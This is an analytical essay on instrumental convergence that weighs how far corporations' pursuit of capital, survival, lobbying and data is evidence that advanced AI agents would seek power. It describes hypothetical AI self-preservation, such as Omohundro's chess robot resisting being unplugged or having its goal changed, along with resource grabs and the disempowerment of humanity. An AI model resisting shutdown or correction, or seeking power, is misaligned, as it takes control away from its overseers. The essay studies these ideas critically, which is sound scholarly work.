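# Corporations and convergent sub-goals: how far firms are a guide to advanced AI agents

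## Convergent sub-goals and the corporation: the background

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same few things as means to those goals, such as resources, information and their own survival. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions in order to reach a goal. Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) use the thesis to predict the behaviour of advanced AI agents, which are systems that plan and act in the world over many steps to reach a goal. Some of them add that business corporations are an existing example of such convergence. An oil company and a toymaker sell different things, yet both build up capital and lobby against rules that would cost them money, and the people in charge of each work hard to keep it in business. How much we can learn about AI from this similarity depends on exactly what the thesis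 claims and on what sort of thing a corporation is.

### Final goals and convergent sub-goals

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. A convergent sub-goal is a means, such as money or survival, that serves a very wide range of final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone files one for its own sake, but a person who wants to raise children and a person who wants to climb mountains both file, because the trouble that follows from not filing would get in the way of either goal. So we can guess that a stranger files taxes even if we know nothing about their ambitions. The thesis is that we can make the same sort of guess about AI agents whose final goals nobody knows.

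Bostrom was building on the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". In his account, such systems will model their own workings and improve themselves. They will also make their goals explicit as a utility function (a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better) and act more and more like the rational agent of economics textbooks. Omohundro expected nearly all of them to protect their utility function from tampering and themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

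Omohundro's standard illustration, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop the engineer from unplugging it. It would play less chess if someone changed its goal to include checkers, so it resists the change. It also seeks more computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and tutors. It does all this without anyone programming it to fear death or love money. Its utility function doesn't penalize theft or violence, which is why Omohundro thought a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm.

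Bostrom's 2012 list has five goals: self-preservation, "goal-content integrity" (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers the same material, and John Danaher's summary of it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies likewise begins with self-preservation and goal-content integrity. Bostrom differs from Omohundro mostly in emphasis. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue a goal, such as filing taxes, without feeling an urge to do so. He also thought that for software, preserving its goals could matter more than preserving itself. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy is deleted, provided that another with the same goals keeps running.

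### Being useful and being pursued

Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis makes two claims, joined by the words "implying that". The first, the usefulness claim, is that achieving certain sub-goals would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across many different final goals and situations. The second, the pursuit claim, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those sub-goals. The pursuit claim is stronger, so much depends on whether the usefulness claim does imply it.

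The usefulness claim can be true and the pursuit claim false:

A student has a chemistry exam on Friday, and the best textbook is in German. Knowing German would help her, but she does not try to learn it because that would take the whole week.

Suppose an agent that ignores the sub-goal reaches its final goal with probability $p$. If it could achieve the sub-goal without spending any time or money, this would rise to $p+b$. In practice, the sub-goal uses time and money that could have gone straight into the final goal, which lowers the probability by $c$. The usefulness claim requires only that $b$ be above zero for most final goals. A rational agent will pursue the sub-goal only if $b$ is larger than $c$, and $b-c$ is larger than the gain from anything else it could do with the same effort.

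Bostrom recognised this, and his paper gives many cases in which a sub-goal is not worth pursuing. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. His argument for unlimited resource acquisition assumes that $c$ is very small. He imagines a superintelligence without rivals that can build self-copying space probes, so that one launch is enough to colonise everything within reach. Even an agent that wanted just 32 paperclips might then keep gathering resources to recount them, as long as the extra checks used up nothing it valued. Bostrom allows that without such technology, or among competitors of similar power, acquiring more resources may often not be worthwhile.

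Every existing firm (any business organisation, whether or not it is a corporation) is in that second position. So the most dramatic version of the thesis does not apply to existing firms, and a firm that is content to stay small is not a counter-example to it.

An agent may not pursue a useful sub-goal for reasons other than cost. Another of its final goals may rule the sub-goal out, an exception Omohundro allows for with the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted". The agent may not notice that the sub-goal would help, though Bostrom expects this to happen less often as agents become more intelligent. It may also fail to act consistently on its goals.

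In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argued that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by his own standards. A system that can redesign itself has a reason to find and remove such loops, and Omohundro held that a system free of all vulnerabilities of this general kind must behave as if it had a utility function. In his paper, Bostrom reasonably argues that agents won't always bother to remove them. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its incoherence loses little by leaving it alone and saves itself the work of fixing it.

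In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes the consistent kind of agent. He represents ignorance about its final goals by drawing its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Roughly, a sub-goal is convergent if a rational agent with goals drawn in this way is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is such a sub-goal. But he also proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about what the agent wants. For example, whether a ship or a printing press gives its owner more power depends on whether the owner wants to trade or to preach. In those situations the thesis gives no prediction. On his account, it gives better predictions for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.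 Other philosophers are more doubtful. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some convergent sub-goals but does not count power among them, and that Thorstad thinks the existing mathematical proofs don't establish as much as the people relying on them need.

### What a corporation is

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as one party. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Lawyers call this legal personality. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) finds the term misleading and would prefer "legal agent", since a corporation is so unlike a person in the everyday sense. One difference is that a corporation has no natural lifespan, and it keeps its contracts and property when founders die and staff leave.

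A corporation's factories and bank account belong to the corporation itself, not to its shareholders. If it fails, the shareholders lose what they put into their shares, but creditors cannot ordinarily claim the shareholders' houses. This limited liability is a large part of why thousands of strangers will put money into a business that none of them watches closely. It also means that when a corporation does more damage than it can pay for, somebody other than the shareholders bears the rest.

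The shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints and oversees the senior managers, who run the business from day to day. In law the corporation is a single actor, but its acts are the work of many people, each with a salary and a career to think about.

The common claim that the law obliges a corporation to maximise profit is at most half right in the United States, where the best-known rulings come from. The case usually cited for it is *Dodge v. Ford*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends out of the Ford Motor Company's large surplus, and talked of spreading the benefits of the business to workers and car buyers. The Dodge brothers, who were minority shareholders, sued him. The court held that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and it made the company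 pay a dividend. But it refused to stop Ford's planned expansion, because judges are not experts in business.

That refusal is closer to what courts usually do. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in the corporation's best interests, and whoever sues them has to prove otherwise. Kuipers describes the main exceptions. In 2010 a Delaware court found that the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had failed in their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of share value. In a takeover, a board that fights off a bidder must show that the bid was a threat and that its response was reasonable. In doing so, it may consider employees, customers and the community. Once a sale is inevitable, it must get the shareholders the highest price.

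Kuipers concludes that directors may lawfully weigh interests other than those of shareholders if they can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders. He is not a lawyer, but he has support from legal scholars, and the condition is easy to meet in ordinary business. For example, directors can justify a pay rise because it helps keep good staff, or keeping a river clean because it maintains good relations with neighbours. American courts state a purpose for the business corporation but leave almost all choices to the board. This legal purpose is unlike the chess robot's utility function, which settles every choice the robot makes.

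### Four pairings

The comparison is about as old as the thesis itself. In that September 2007 talk, Omohundro already described American corporations, with their mandate to maximise profit, as analogs of the AI systems he had in mind. By December 2017 the comparison had reached general readers through Common Dreams' *AI Has Already Taken Over. It's Called the Corporation* (2017) and, at about the same time, versions by the science-fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross.

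It comes down to four pairs, each of which matches something that an AI agent might seek with something that corporations do.

| Convergent sub-goal | Place in the early lists | Corporate behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | On the lists of both Omohundro and Bostrom | Accumulating capital |
| Self-preservation | On both lists | Avoiding bankruptcy, break-up and unwanted takeover |
| Influence over one's overseers | On neither list as an entry of its own | Lobbying legislators and regulators |
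| Information | Under resources in Omohundro, under cognitive enhancement in Bostrom | Gathering data about customers |

The third row, power, has the least support in the early papers. As Tarsney remarks, it plays little explicit part in Omohundro's 2008 paper or Bostrom's 2012 paper, and later writers made it central. Still, it is not hard to derive. The chess robot has a reason to care about whoever can unplug it, and a bank has much the same reason to care about a regulator who can revoke its licence.

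The first row has a different problem, which goes back to Omohundro's original description of corporations as analogs of AI agents "with the only goal being acquisition". If acquisition is a corporation's final goal, its accumulated capital is no evidence of convergence, because convergence is about agents that want other things and seek money as a means to them. Profit is also a means for shareholders, who want dividends for many different purposes. But that shows convergence among the shareholders, and nobody disputed that people with varied ambitions want money.

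Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, claims more broadly that the drives apply to any system trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. The other three rows are stronger examples of this broader claim, since nobody supposes that a corporation exists to lobby or to collect customer records. But the oil company and the toymaker still differ much more in their products and circumstances than in what their shareholders expect of them. Bostrom's usefulness claim covers a wide range of both final goals and situations. For-profit corporations vary a great deal in their situations but rather little in their final goals, so a test of the claim about goals needs organisations that do not exist to make a profit, such as charities and churches.

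## What the comparison is used to prove

People who compare corporations with AI agents are often making different arguments. Some only want to explain what a convergent sub-goal is. Others offer firms as evidence that AI agents will seek money and power, or argue that we should worry about corporations instead. Nearly all the firms they discuss exist to make a profit, which matters a lot to some of these arguments and hardly at all to others.

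### Illustration

Someone might explain that an AI agent could seek money whatever its goal, "much as an oil company and a toymaker both do". The two companies may be there only to make an abstract idea easier to picture. A reader can check by deleting them. If the case for expecting AI agents to seek money is just as strong without them, they were only an illustration.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a January 2018 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander uses the comparison to counter a common misunderstanding about AI, that a machine clever enough to understand what people value would have to care about it. He classes corporations and future superintelligent machines together as "non-human optimizers", along with evolution, which optimises for reproductive fitness. His example is Facebook. Its staff all know that people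 enjoy meaningful offline relationships, so in a sense Facebook knows it too, but the company has no incentive to act on the knowledge. Alexander also warns against taking the comparison too far.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws a different lesson from corporations. According to a summary of his lectures, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, he repeated a description of corporations as "profit-maximising algorithms" and thought it silly to blame them, since "we're the ones who wrote the rules". This fits his diagnosis of AI in *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022), where he describes a "standard model" of research in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. He thinks this model will fail outside the laboratory because nobody can state human preferences completely and correctly, and a very capable machine will pursue the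 objective as stated.

Russell uses corporations to illustrate a badly chosen final goal more than a convergent sub-goal. If a factory dumps waste in a river because treating it costs money, the problem is its goal of profit with no allowance for the river. If it also lobbies against the river inspectors, it is pursuing a convergent sub-goal. The two are connected, since Russell also expects machines to take "preemptive steps" to make sure they achieve their objectives. But someone could agree with him about badly chosen objectives and still doubt that very different goals lead to the same means.

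Russell defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, and he applies the concept to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. A definition this broad is fine for illustration, but it won't support an inference from firms to AI, because thermostats also meet it and nobody would draw conclusions about power-seeking from them.

### Evidence

The argument that treats firms as evidence goes like this:

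1. Firms in very different businesses seek money, survival, influence and information.
2. They seek these things because the things help them reach their goals, whatever those goals are.
3. The same things would help AI agents with very different goals.
4. So AI agents with very different goals will probably seek them too.

Step 3 is the claim that certain sub-goals are useful to agents, and step 4 is the claim that agents pursue them. The comparison with firms is meant to support the inference from step 3 to step 4 by showing that agents do pursue what is useful to them.

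In 2023 there was little direct evidence about AI systems. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong conceptual arguments that some AI systems would seek power, and formal proofs for certain idealised systems, but no convincing example outside toy environments. Her review, for the research group AI Impacts, drew on interviews with six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. When she says that the conceptual argument seems strong, she quotes one of the six, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who found instrumental convergence a very clear argument and added that "we can observe some of these effects in human systems and corporations".

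This was a passing remark, but such examples did influence her views. AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* reports that her view of AI risk rested about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples. She gave a theoretical argument more weight when there were also examples of it, as with instrumental convergence. Even so, she thought the evidence for power-seeking was quite uncertain, and noted that it is hard to tell power-seeking from rational action. The same difficulty arises with firms, since a company that keeps a year's wages in the bank may be gathering power or just being prudent.

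That was the evidence as of 2023. Where researchers can observe AI agents directly, their observations are better evidence about AI than anything companies do.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) has a more basic objection. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that defenders of the thesis treat a sub-goal's usefulness as enough to show that agents will pursue it. He quotes three recent papers that state the thesis only as a claim that certain sub-goals are useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

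He adds that arguments for catastrophe need a stronger claim than the pursuit claim. This stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Most people want a salary, but few would commit a serious crime to get rich, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

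A common defence of the stronger claim is that AI agents will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will conflict with those of the people they are meant to serve. Thorstad replies that a little misalignment is not enough, since even a system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned. For the defence to work, agents must see far too little wrong with disempowering humanity, or want something else enough to do it anyway. To suggest that language models are not like this, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave moral reasons.

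This is weak evidence. Hadshar had warned that a language model may express a desire for power merely because its training data contains similar text, and a model may express scruples for the same reason.

Another defence is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, where shutdown is a state it cannot leave. They considered every way of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states, and proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many shuffles favour an option that keeps more states within reach as favour shutdown. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, and so shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with the value of a state in another room, the agent will go to that room instead. But an agent acts on the values it actually has, so we can learn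 little about what any particular agent will do by counting shuffles.

Firms might seem to provide the missing evidence. They are actual organisations, so nobody has to count imaginary ones, and they not only find money useful but give up other things to get it. A firm whose managers care about its workers, its town and its reputation still tries to make money. So firms are some evidence that an agent can have several goals and still pursue a convergent sub-goal.

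Companies give much less support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They buy up rivals and lobby governments, but none offers an example of a bid for permanent control over everyone. Perhaps the people who run them have scruples like Thorstad's. Or perhaps companies hold back because none could hope to succeed. Robert Miles argues in a talk that companies are far less able than a superintelligence would be, and an Arbital article stresses the same point. If that is why they hold back, their restraint is little evidence of how a more capable agent would behave.

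Even firms' ordinary pursuit of convergent sub-goals is evidence about AI only if step 2 of the argument is true. Firms might seek money, for example, for reasons unrelated to its usefulness for their goals.

### Displacement

Other writers point to corporations to draw attention away from AI. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries. It redesigns itself to pick more of them, and ends up destroying civilisation to turn the surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang wondered why so many technologists took this seriously. His argument, in outline, is:

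1. The AI in such stories pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, destroys its competitors and answers to nobody.
2. Technology companies already behave like this.
3. Nothing in the idea of superintelligence requires such behaviour.
4. So technologists expect it of AI because it is how they do business themselves.
5. So their fears don't show that AI is a real threat, and the companies are what we should worry about.

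Chiang argues in his essay that corporations lack insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He used to find it odd that an AI could be clever enough to defeat humanity and yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations don't do this either. The people who run them presumably could, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for it and learn to let the market decide what is good. Uber, for example, wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang thought governments should make up for this lack of insight through regulation but had left the internet almost entirely unregulated.

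He considered the idea that warnings about AI were a ploy to distract the public from the sale of its data, but rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who stood to gain from such a ploy, was complacent about AI. He wanted companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but he did not want to abolish it.

In his Slate Star Codex post, written in reply, Alexander grants that companies and superintelligent machines would be alike in some ways, but he doesn't see how this makes the machines less of a threat. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but it would be absurd to say that stars are the real fusion power plants and conclude that nobody will ever build one. If anything, stars are a reason to think that fusion power is possible. Similarly, if Chiang is right that companies full of ordinary people can pursue a goal well past the point of harm, it is a little easier to believe that a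 machine could.

Alexander also distrusts explanations by projection because anyone can make one up. He makes one up for black holes, in which physicists imagined stars that swallow everything nearby because star physicists like Einstein had helped science departments swallow money that should have gone to the humanities. He also disputes the history behind step 4. The worry about AI came from Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago. Philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. So even a correct account of why the billionaires believe it would not explain where the idea came from.

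The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) agreed with Alexander in *Two excellent contemporary writers*. He reads Chiang as arguing that superintelligent AI and capitalism both optimise for something that doesn't quite match human well-being, and that only capitalism is a real danger because only capitalism exists. Häggström calls this conclusion a non sequitur. He is right about the argument as he states it, because something that doesn't exist yet may still hurt people later.

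But that leaves out step 3. Chiang thought that a superintelligence might just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans to understand. One commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that this was an argument about AI itself and needed an answer. Another gave the usual answer, that a powerful machine that cared only about proving theorems could use the atoms in your body to build itself a bigger brain and prove better theorems. This is instrumental convergence again, and it is a good answer to the suggestion that a theorem-prover must be harmless. By Thorstad's standard, though, it establishes only that the machine would have a use for the atoms.

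Several commenters thought that Alexander had missed the point. One of them, komponisto, wrote that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, which he thought dangerous for the kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, and this reading does not make the essay an argument that AI is safe. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) had already described the essay as being about predatory capitalism, and a later remark by Chiang fits this reading. NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as saying that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us".

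This defence works for most of the essay. Chiang's claims about Uber would be just as true if nobody had ever imagined a superintelligence. But he also wrote that fears of AI, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and that "we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division". Those are claims about AI, and Alexander's objections apply to them.

A more modest argument for displacement would avoid the objections. Chiang suspected that people work on friendly AI because it is more fun to think about than industry regulation. If he was right, regulating companies might deserve more attention than it gets, even if AI is dangerous. But to show that, someone would have to estimate how bad each problem is and how much the extra attention would help, and the resemblance between companies and AI is no use for either estimate.

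### Slow AI

Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) grouped Charles Stross with Chiang, and they do share the suspicion that technology billionaires see their own companies in the machines they fear. But Stross wanted to predict what AI would do. Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a computer congress in Leipzig in December 2017, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and asked what their history could teach us about the electronic kind. His reasoning was roughly this:

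1. Whatever a corporation makes, it needs revenue, because without it the corporation will go bust or a bigger one will swallow it.
2. So corporations sometimes try to change their surroundings to keep the money coming in, for instance by lobbying.
3. Regulators often fail to stop them, because industries capture the regulators or because the law is too slow.
4. Electronic AI changes even faster than corporations do.
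5. So regulators will probably do worse against electronic AI.

Step 1 is very close to the thesis of instrumental convergence. Stross mentions electric vehicle makers, brewers and life insurers, whose overt goals differ but who all need revenue to pursue them. He also recognises that real corporations are less single-minded than the AI in Musk's story. Besides their overt goal, they seek profit and new markets, and they have to accommodate the wishes of whoever is in charge.

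His main example for step 2 is the car industry, which paid for lobbyists, and for bribes when it could get away with them, to get laws that favour cars. He also gives two examples of slow law. The EU's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways of tracking visitors. Uber had been in business for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

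Stross rejects the technological singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will soon transform everything, but he still forecasts harm from AI. He compares the singularity to a religion, and in 2017 he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI would arrive soon. He expected software that optimises itself and that humans can't understand, and he thought this was dangerous enough. The first danger he listed was political propaganda that uses social-media data to find and persuade individual voters.

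Part of the forecast doesn't depend on companies being like AIs. Stross blames a decision in 1995 to pay for the web through advertising. Advertisers want attention, so the companies that sell advertising built software to hold it, and the software learned to show people threats and horrors because people look at them. In his account, the companies shape the software's behaviour by choosing what it is for.

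The argument from slow corporations to fast AI does rely on the two being alike. Stross jokes in the same talk that a Boeing 737 and a seagull both fly, but the Boeing doesn't lay eggs. He meant that software can be useful without having anything like a human mind, but the example is an equally good reason to be careful about his description of corporations as "slow AIs".

### When an analogy is strong

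The comparison can also support the reassuring argument that, since corporations often have goals that differ from ours and we still live with them, we can probably live with AI agents too. The researcher Katja Grace has made a similar argument.

Except for illustration, these uses mostly rest on an argument from analogy, which infers that two things that share some features also share another. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal relations among the features within each. Many similarities give little support to the conclusion unless the shared features help to cause the further one. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha proposed a related test. Whoever offers the analogy must state how the features are connected in the familiar case, and no important difference can break that connection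 in the new case.

Alexander's stars are a convenient example. A star releases energy by fusing hydrogen, so we can expect a power plant that fused hydrogen to release energy too, because the cause is the same. A star also holds itself together for billions of years without a container, but it does so by gravity. A power plant is far too small for that, so we can't expect it to do without a container, whatever else it has in common with a star.

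To compare firms with AI agents, we therefore need to know why firms seek money. If managers work out that money will help with whatever the firm is trying to do, the same reason applies to an AI agent that plans ahead. Stross's explanation, that firms without revenue disappear, applies to AI agents only if those that fail to bring in resources disappear too. If firms seek money because their shareholders want dividends, that reason doesn't apply to an AI agent without shareholders.

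Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that agents with varied goals generally pursue money because it is useful. If the claim is true, there is a 95% chance that firms would pile up money as they do. If it is false, shareholders and the threat of bankruptcy might still make firms behave in almost the same way, so the chance is 90%. The behaviour of firms should then raise this person's confidence only to

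$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}\approx 51\%.$$

If nothing else could easily explain the behaviour, and the 90% were 20%, the answer would be about 83%.

A charity at little risk of bankruptcy would be a better test here too. If a foundation with a large endowment also piles up money, neither shareholders nor fear of bankruptcy can be the reason, though its managers may simply like running something big.

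## Whether a corporation is an agent with goals of its own

To treat firms as evidence about AI agents, we have to assume that firms seek money because it helps them reach their goals. But a firm may have no goals of its own. The people in it certainly have goals, and when a newspaper reports that an airline "wants" a new runway, the word may just be shorthand for what those people want.

### The firm as a market and as a coalition

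The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling thought it a mistake to credit firms with motives. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), they described a corporation as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus of contracts, a point where many separate agreements meet. Shareholders put in money in return for whatever is left after the others are paid, lenders put it in for interest, and staff work for wages. On this view, a firm's behavior is the outcome of all their bargaining, much as the price of wheat is the outcome of bargaining among farmers and millers, and people don't usually think the wheat market is trying to do anything.

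Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes firms as coalitions whose members never fully settle their conflicts. The sales department wants every product in stock, the production department wants long runs of one product, and the finance department wants as little stock as possible. Each gets a target that it can usually meet. Managers deal with late deliveries when customers complain and with costs when the bank complains, and they rarely consider the two together. A firm can therefore have contradictory goals for years.

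If this is right, it undermines the comparison with AI. Omohundro's chess robot seeks money because money helps it win at chess, but a bundle of contracts and quarrels has no goal that money could serve. "The firm wants money" would be shorthand for facts about shareholders, managers and lenders, and the oil company and the toymaker would be no better examples of convergent sub-goals than two wheat markets.

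A corporation is an agent with goals of its own only if it is a group agent, which is an organised group with beliefs, goals and actions that are not reducible to those of any one member. Voting is an obvious way for a group to form beliefs and goals, but it can fail at both.

### Two votes that go wrong

Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a second factory. They all agree that the company should build it if demand will grow and the financing is safe, and not otherwise.

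| | Demand will grow | Financing is safe | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board, by majority vote, accepts that demand will grow and that the financing is safe while rejecting the expansion that follows from those judgments. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No rule for combining yes-or-no judgments on connected questions like these can at once allow members any consistent set of opinions, give every member the same weight, treat every question alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

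Goals can go wrong in a similar way. Mary, Omar and Jane own a company in equal shares and have to decide what to do with its spare cash:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Expand | Pay dividend | Hold cash |
| Omar | Pay dividend | Hold cash | Expand |
| Jane | Hold cash | Expand | Pay dividend |

Mary and Jane prefer expanding to paying a dividend. Mary and Omar prefer a dividend to holding the cash. Omar and Jane prefer holding the cash to expanding, so the majority preferences of the three form a cycle.

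Suppose the company starts by holding cash, and its lawyers charge £10,000 each time it changes its plans. Its three owners vote two to one to pay a dividend instead, then two to one to drop the dividend and expand, then two to one to drop the expansion and hold the cash. The company is back where it began, £30,000 poorer. Omohundro's driver burns fuel around San Francisco Bay in the same kind of loop because the driver's own preferences are inconsistent, whereas each of the company's owners has consistent preferences.

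A real company would stop after a vote or two, and the result would depend on the order of the votes. If the owners first choose between a dividend and cash, the dividend wins and then loses to expansion. If they first choose between expansion and cash, cash wins and then loses to the dividend. The option that comes up last always wins, so the company's apparent preference is the choice of whoever writes the agenda.

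Cycles like this need not be common. If three owners each ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would give a cycle. Owners of the same business don't rank at random, since most of them want a good return on their shares. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majorities won't cycle if the options can be put in a line, say from cautious to bold, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. A single owner with 51% of the votes also prevents cycles. Cycles are more likely where members want quite different things, as Cyert and March's departments do.

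### Procedures that make a group consistent

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations, unlike crowds, have an internal decision structure. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes this structure as an organisation chart and rules for making corporate decisions. It combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision. For example, one executive may vote for a merger because it will make him famous, and another because she is tired of arguing. The board's resolution gives the purpose as reaching new customers, and hundreds of people then act on it. On French's view, the corporation is merging to reach new customers, even if nobody voted for that reason.

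List and Pettit developed a fuller account in *Group Agency* (2011). In List's version, as Fourie reports it, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. An organisation can qualify if its procedures keep these states consistent. For instance, the three directors could vote only on demand and financing, and treat the results as settling whether to expand. They would then build the factory even though two of them oppose it.

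A third condition makes the result stranger. Suppose the factory must also be able to open on time, and each director doubts a different one of the three conditions but accepts the other two. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the board decides to expand. Yet if asked separately, all three directors would say that the company should not expand. No director shares the board's judgment, even though it depends entirely on what the directors think and on the rule for combining their votes.

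Directors might not go along with this. A director who is sure that the factory is a mistake can vote against a condition he privately accepts, and if enough directors do so, the board will reach the same decision as it would have in a direct vote. Boards keep to the procedure because other people hold the company to its earlier statements. A board that assured its bank in March that the financing was safe will find it awkward to tell its staff in June that it wasn't.

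A chief executive who decided everything would make the firm consistent much more easily, but the firm's goals would then be hers. Kuipers accepts this for tiny corporations, whose agency he thinks is effectively indistinguishable from that of the people who created them. So the most unified firms are often poor candidates for being agents in their own right. A group agent has to rely on its rules for consistency, and they can provide only a limited degree of it.

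The philosopher Manuel Velasquez rejects group agency altogether, and Fourie calls his objection the strongest sustained one. Velasquez holds that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation merely carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. In later work he distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, which requires a conscious mind that literally has beliefs and purposes, from the "as-if" kind that we ascribe to groups by analogy or for legal convenience.

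Whether a firm literally has a purpose may matter a great deal in deciding if it can deserve blame, but it matters much less in predicting what the firm will do. A chess program has no conscious wish to win, but it will still take your queen when that helps it win. Similarly, if a firm reliably chose the means to some end, we could predict that it would seek money, whether or not it literally had a purpose.

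### Apple and Steve Jobs

Kuipers thinks that large corporations are clearly distinct from even their most powerful members. For example, Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which Kuipers argues would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent.

"Fire" is a slightly loose word for what happened to Jobs. Apple's board backed the chief executive, John Sculley, in a struggle with him. Jobs lost control of the Macintosh division, stayed on for a few months as chairman with little to do, and then resigned. A bigger problem with the inference is that his departure shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was an agent. A crowd can turn on the person who called it together without having beliefs and goals of its own.

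Kuipers recognises that one could also see the episode as a political fight among senior managers. He replies that a corporation can make decisions through such fights, much as a brain may settle on one response through competition among neurons. That may be so, but a fight can also produce a winner without the group having decided anything, as in a palace coup.

The board later pushed Sculley out in 1993 as results worsened, replaced his successor in 1996, and removed the next chief executive in 1997. Jobs had by then returned through Apple's purchase of his new company, and he was soon in charge. Over twelve years Apple removed one leader after another, mostly when money was running short. This fits French's picture of a structure that outlasts the people in it.

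Jobs cancelled most of Apple's products after he returned and took the company in a new direction. Kuipers claims that a corporation's "checks and balances" do a pretty good job of stopping even a founder or chief executive from substantially changing its priorities, but Apple in 1997 fits that claim poorly. The company consistently tried to stay solvent, while what the money was for depended on who was in charge. If Apple was an agent, its convergent sub-goals were easier to identify than its final goal.

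### Agency as whatever predicts well

Some philosophers would say that we need not look so hard inside the firm. Daniel Dennett held that an agent, which he called an intentional system, is anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we treat it as having beliefs and desires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adopts Dennett's method but says many people will find this definition too interpretivist, because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. Fourie reports that List himself takes a realist view of firms, courts and states. Social scientists represent these institutions as goal-directed agents and could not otherwise make sense of what they do.

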